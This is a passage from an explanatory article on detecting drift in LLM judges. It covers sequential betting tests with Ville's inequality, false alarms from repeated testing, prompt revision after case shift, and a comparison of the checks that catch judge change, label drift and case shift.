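If the judge has not changed, $g_i$ averages $q_0$ and the bets are fair, so neither gambler expects to gain. Suppose instead that $q_0$ is 0.5, the bet is 1, and the judge now gives 0.5 to an answer that people gave 0.7. Then $g_i$ is 0.4 and the first gambler's money grows by 10%. After 49 such results in a row, £1 would grow to more than £100.

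In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long the gambler plays. This result, called Ville's inequality, determines the alarm threshold:

$$\frac{2R}{α}$$

$R$ is the number of criteria the judge scores, and each criterion has two gamblers. $α$ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. With five criteria and an $α$ of 10%, the threshold is 100. Each of the ten gamblers has at most a 1% chance of reaching it by luck, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

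The last step of the method is to identify the cause of an alarm. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of answers after the assistant's alarm, the method attributes the alarm to a change in the judge. If the assistant's alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows within that window, the method attributes it to the assistant getting worse. The window is necessary because the changed judge also scores the assistant's answers, so it can set off the assistant's alarm before the anchors have provided enough evidence.

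### What the anchors caught

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on a collection of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on a collection of summaries. The alarm typically came about 500 answers after the change. With only 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 answers, the method detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

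A more lenient judge raises scores, so it could not have made the assistant look worse. In the harder test, the judge was still Gemini 3.1 Pro but had a stricter prompt. With a window of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the lower scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers and in every run on the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more. With a window of 50 answers, it wrongly attributed them to the assistant in 29 of the 120 runs, compared with 10 for the longer window. But with the longer window, the team may have to wait for 300 more answers before it can conclude that the assistant got worse.

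In half of those 120 runs, the assistant had also got worse, and Li counted blaming the judge as correct. A team that gets this verdict should therefore recalibrate the judge and then check the assistant again. The runs all used stored scores from the same two judge changes, so they show how reliably the method catches those changes but are much weaker evidence about other updates. A change that affects only one kind of answer, such as answers about code, would be harder to catch because the monitor pools all the anchors.

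### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

Li also tried what the paper describes as the usual practice, testing the gap between judge and human scores over a rolling window of recent anchors each time a new score arrives. At the standard 5% significance level, this raised false alarms in 75% of the assistant-answer streams and 67% of the summary streams where nothing had changed. The betting method raised them in about 3%.

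The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test at a time chosen in advance. Twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Tests on a rolling window are not independent, because neighbouring windows share most of their data. But the chance of a false alarm still grows as the window moves on to new data, because a single window with an unusual average is enough to trigger one.

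The problem also arises when each test uses all the data so far. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), testing 100 times on data with no real effect produced a false positive 37.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for betting methods like Li's. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that the probability can reach 100% with unlimited data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this "peeking" at p-values. The betting method avoids the problem because Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever getting a false positive, however many times someone looks.

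A team that chooses when to update its judge can avoid most of this problem by running one paired test before each update. Continuous monitoring is more useful when a provider might change the model without notice.

### A prompt fitted to earlier cases

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" differently from Li. They mean any loss of agreement with human evaluators as the cases change, even if the judge stays the same. Their experiments therefore mainly concern case shift.

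The judges, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4, scored 500 turns from online shopping conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. After turn 214, the distribution of human scores changed abruptly. A program revised the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using the human scores available by then. In one method, a stronger model wrote 12 new rubrics each time, and the program tested them on a small set of earlier cases and adopted the best one only if it did better than the current rubric.

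The table compares this method's average error with the original prompt's on the same turns. The judge is GPT-5.4 nano, and "Low-First" and "Split" are two of the three kinds of shift the team tested.

| Turns | Low-First | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 58% lower | 55% lower |
| 215–265, just after the shift | 12% higher | 78% higher |
| 266–417, after the next revision | 11% lower | 106% higher |
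| 418–500, after the last revision | 25% lower | 36% lower |

The revised prompt more than halved the error before the shift, but the original prompt would have been better just after it. Later revisions regained only some of the advantage. Kleinkop and colleagues think the revised prompt had become too specialised to the earlier cases, though their experiments do not prove this.

On the Split stream, the first revision after the shift made the judge even worse. This may be partly because the program, at turn 265, chose among the candidate rubrics using cases from turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. At turn 417, it used cases from turns 164 to 265, half of which came after the shift, and the error then fell. An evaluator who suspects a shift should therefore test any new prompt on cases from after it.

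The damage depended on the method and the kind of shift. With Gemma 4 as the judge, a method that only chose examples for the prompt kept its error 32 to 40% below the original prompt's throughout the Low-First stream. On the third kind of stream, the same method's advantage over the original prompt grew after the shift.

Revising the prompt as soon as errors rose also helped. When the program revised it whenever the average error over the last 20 cases reached 0.4 points, the overall error on the Low-First stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But the program received the average of three human scores immediately after every case, and a company that could get those scores would have little need for an LLM judge. If experts labelled one case in 20, 20 labels would span 400 cases, and the judge's error could stay high for most of them before anyone noticed.

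### Finding case shift with fresh labels

Suppose a judge agrees with examiners on 95% of short answers and 75% of long ones. If long answers rise from 10% to 50% of the total, overall agreement falls from 93% to 85%, but results on the anchors would look normal.

An exam board could predict this drop in agreement by counting the long answers, without any new expert labels. If experts then labelled a fresh random sample and agreement was 85%, the new mix of answers would be enough to explain the drop. If agreement was only 75%, something else would have changed too. Counting works only for kinds of cases the board already has labels for, so a new kind of question would still need new expert labels.

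Netflix's weekly human ratings, described earlier, provide such labels. Kong and colleagues sample more heavily from newly added titles and check them separately, since a shift is likely to appear there first. They score the judge and each human rater against the majority label. An alert goes out if the judge's score falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' average.

This allows for weeks when the cases are hard for people too, but it can hide a real decline. If three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%, their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge can fall to 80% without an alert. With only three raters, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the limit could move a lot from week to week. The raters also have an advantage over the judge, because their votes help determine the majority label.

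### What each check can detect

Frozen anchors do not reveal label drift. Suppose the bank's lower limit on unsecured loans, described earlier, makes 20 of its 200 anchors non-compliant. If nobody gives the judge the new limit, the anchor monitor will show no change even though 20 verdicts are now wrong.

When the team updates the judge's prompt, the judge flags those 20 loans, and the anchor monitor may raise an alarm. The judge has changed, but reversing the update would bring back the old mistakes. After a rule change, the team needs to relabel the affected anchors and record a new baseline with the updated judge. The team should also compare the judge's verdicts on the other 180 anchors before and after the update, since the new prompt may have changed those by accident.

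| Check | Judge change | Label drift | Case shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current judge re-scores frozen anchors | Yes, but it also flags a correct update to a new rule | No | No |
| Experts relabel a random sample of old cases | No | Yes | No |
| The team counts new cases by type | No | No | Yes, for the types it counts |
| The team tracks the judge's average score on new cases | Sometimes, but a change in the work can look the same | No | Sometimes, but a judge change can look the same |
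| Experts label a fresh random sample of new cases | Yes, if agreement changes, but not the cause | Yes, if agreement changes, but not the cause | Yes, if agreement changes, but not the cause |
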